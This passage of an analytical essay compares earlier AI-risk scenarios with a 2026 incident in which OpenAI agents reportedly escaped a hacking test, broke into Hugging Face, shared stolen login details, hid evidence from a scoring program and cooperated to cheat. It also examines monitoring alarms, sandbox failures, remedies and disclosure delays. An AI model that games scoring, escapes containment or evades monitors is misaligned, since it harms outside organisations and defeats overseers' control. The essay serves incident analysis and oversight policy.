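|---|---|---|---|
| An unreleased model causes the danger inside a company | Yes | Yes | No, its origin is unknown |
| Agents act faster than people can respond | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody knows at first who is responsible | No | No | Yes |
| The developer holds facts that outsiders need | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agents meant to work alone start cooperating | No | No, they work together by design | Unclear |
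| The agents want a better test score | No, only "unintended" goals | Partly, since training distorts their goals | No, they have no known motive |
| A routine test is where the harm begins | No | No, tests reveal the danger | No |

METR's article comes closest to what happened on the point that matters most for prevention. It warned that agents could pursue unintended goals during a company's internal use, or even during training, when a test before release would come too late. The agents at OpenAI first exchanged messages during training. The article recommended better monitoring inside companies, which OpenAI promised, among other measures, after the attack.

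But METR also recommended testing for dangerous abilities earlier, and the attack came out of such a test. That doesn't make the advice wrong, since a company that never tests its models won't know what they can do. The article described testing as a way to measure danger and didn't mention that a test could itself do harm.

None of the three texts gave the agents the right motive. Colonel Hamilton's drone story came closer. His imaginary drone attacks whatever keeps it from earning points, and the real agents attacked a company because they thought it could help them get past the scoring program. But the drone cares only about its own score, while some agents at OpenAI volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help other agents cheat.

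Jackson (2026), a researcher at RAND, writes in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that much of the strategic thinking about AI has concentrated on extremes, such as human extinction or enormous abundance. He expects frequent "normal accidents" between those extremes and thinks planners neglect them. The term comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that in complex, tightly connected systems, small failures will sooner or later combine in ways nobody foresaw. The month of events that began with a crashed software service is also an example. The small failures at OpenAI included unsolvable tasks, a shared service, and an alarm that staff investigated and then set aside.

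Perrow's idea explains how the agents got out better than it explains what they did next. Hundreds of agents divided up the work, shared stolen login details and tried to hide evidence from the scoring program. A defender at Hugging Face would have had good reason to treat them as an adversary. Planners who separate accidents from attacks would have had trouble classifying this case, because it started as an accident and became an attack that no person intended.

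### Finding a match afterwards

It is easy to find a prophetic scenario after the event. Suppose 100 authors write scenarios without any special insight, and each scenario has a 30 percent chance of containing any one of the seven features in the table. The chance that a particular scenario contains at least five of them is only about 2.9 percent. But the chance that at least one of the 100 does is

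1 − (1 − 0.029)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Someone who read only that scenario would think its author remarkably perceptive. Real scenarios aren't independent, because authors read one another, but there are many more than 100 to choose from.

The table is biased in a similar way because its rows come from the attack. A list of everything in the three texts would make them look much less accurate. METR's article names three dangers inside companies: theft of a model, misuse by employees, and an AI pursuing unintended goals. Only the third resembles what happened. The article's examples of it include agents that copy themselves to outside computers and recruit human supporters, but OpenAI reports neither. In Robot Insurgency, the agents kill people and seize factories. In *AI 2027*, an AI deceives its makers as part of a long-term plan. METR found agents that wanted to tamper with records, but whenever the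 agents gave a reason, it was to fool the scoring program, not people.

These misses don't refute the texts, because METR's article gives no dates and *AI 2027* sets its most dangerous events in 2027 or later. But readers who don't count events that haven't happened yet against a text shouldn't give it full credit for one that has. The attack supports METR's claim that models can do harm before release, but it is much weaker evidence that such models will try to take control of a company.

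Researchers could make a fairer comparison by collecting every scenario about AI agents published before July 2026, including the forgotten ones. One group of readers would write down the specific claims in each scenario, while another group, working separately, would list the features of every serious incident since then. The researchers would then count the claims that came true, the claims that didn't, and the incidents that no scenario resembled. The last count would be especially useful to planners because it gives some idea of how often to expect surprises. Nobody seems to have done this yet.

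### The developer knows first

Hugging Face noticed the attack on its own systems and announced it within days. But when OpenAI's agents accessed a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June, the Australian government didn't learn of it until 10 September, 84 days later. OpenAI had become aware of the access in August.

The two delays here need different remedies. OpenAI took 44 to 74 days to find out, depending on which day in August it did, and better monitoring could shorten that. For the remaining 10 to 40 days, OpenAI knew but the government didn't. Shortening this second delay requires only a deadline for telling the people affected, not better technology. The officials in RAND's exercises complained about the same information gap, but they at least knew there had been an attack, whereas a government that doesn't know about an incident can't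 ask the developer for its records.

Even after the Hugging Face attack became public, outsiders depended on OpenAI for nearly everything they learned about its agents. METR's team spent six days at the company. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the records the team read date from 7 July or later. The access to the Medicare portal fell outside that period by eight days, and the first messages in May were also excluded. The team couldn't question the research model that had done most of the damage. OpenAI could remove any information that wasn't already public, but METR says nothing removed was important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise.

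The investigators speak well of OpenAI's cooperation. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and invited them back twice when they said the data were incomplete. METR took no payment, though it used free access to OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. METR also admits that some of its drafting and redaction decisions were influenced by knowing that its report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, but it stands by its conclusions.

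The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants later investigations to go further. Outsiders would find out whether particular training runs reinforced the bad behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause, which could take weeks or months. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion thinks voluntary access isn't enough and proposes a law that would force companies to accept neutral investigators after a serious incident. The proposal is based on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes.

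With a legal duty, investigators wouldn't need to worry about being invited back, but companies might be slower to write down their own mistakes. That risk seems worth accepting for attacks on other organisations, because the victims never agreed to take part in the test.

### Did any safeguard work?

Several safeguards partly worked. The alarm of 27 June detected the agents, but the people who received it let the test continue. The alarm of 19 July eventually led to the culprit, six days after the attack had ended. Hugging Face found the intrusion, shut the agents out and replaced stolen login details. These are ordinary computer security measures that a company would also want against human criminals. They limited the damage, but there is no sign that anyone adopted them because of a scenario about rogue AI.

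OpenAI isolated the agents with a specific threat in mind. It had designed its test environment partly to prevent uncontrolled connections to the internet, but this safeguard depended too much on one shared service, and the agents found several ways through.

OpenAI used software to monitor its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. The people who set up this monitoring had anticipated this kind of failure, but OpenAI had concentrated on agents that wrote code for its employees and paid less attention to agents in training and testing, where the failure occurred.

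The test also came from a threat model. OpenAI measures hacking skill partly because criminals might use its models, and it switches off safeguards to get an accurate measurement. To prepare for human attackers, it therefore gave very capable agents, under reduced restrictions, tasks that some of them couldn't complete. This precaution against an adversary made an accident more likely, as it had with the missiles kept ready to launch.

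OpenAI might have been able to keep more protection in place without spoiling the test. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI gave agents the instructions and software setup it uses for a commercial coding product. Their tendency to attack systems outside the task fell to less than one percent of its earlier level. An instruction to leave other companies alone needn't stop a model from attacking the practice target, so a tester could include it and still measure hacking skill. The result needs independent confirmation, particularly since a similar instruction in Anthropic's blackmail tests left more than a third of the bad behaviour in place.

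### When in doubt, stop

OpenAI shut down the research model and its derivatives in late July and locked away copies of them. It removed the shared software service from the research environment and now requires untrusted AI code to run on isolated virtual machines. Two separate layers of network controls surround these machines, so one mistake shouldn't let an agent out. The company is also building tools to stop a category of tests all at once, and is extending its monitoring of written reasoning to training and testing.

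One change addresses the mistake of 27 June, when the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. Staff are now expected to pause an activity if an alarm indicates a serious breach and they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

The rule will work only if false alarms are rare. Suppose a company runs 20,000 agents and the monitor wrongly flags one in 1,000. Staff then spend up to ten hours investigating 20 false alarms, at up to half an hour each. If the monitor wrongly flags one in 100, they have 200 false alarms and up to 100 hours of work, and they will be strongly tempted to assume the next alarm is false too.

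OpenAI says that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the company made this claim after studying the attack in detail, when it knew what behaviour to look for. A better test would be to plant a different kind of misbehaviour among thousands of harmless runs, without telling the people on call, and record how long they take to stop it and how many harmless runs they stop by mistake.

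METR's agreement with OpenAI didn't cover the planned remedies, so its investigation provides no independent evidence that they will work. Outsiders could start by checking the 30-minute rule. They would need OpenAI to disclose how many serious alarms it has had since August, how many led to a pause, and how long each pause took. If there have been many alarms and no pauses, OpenAI probably isn't following the rule.
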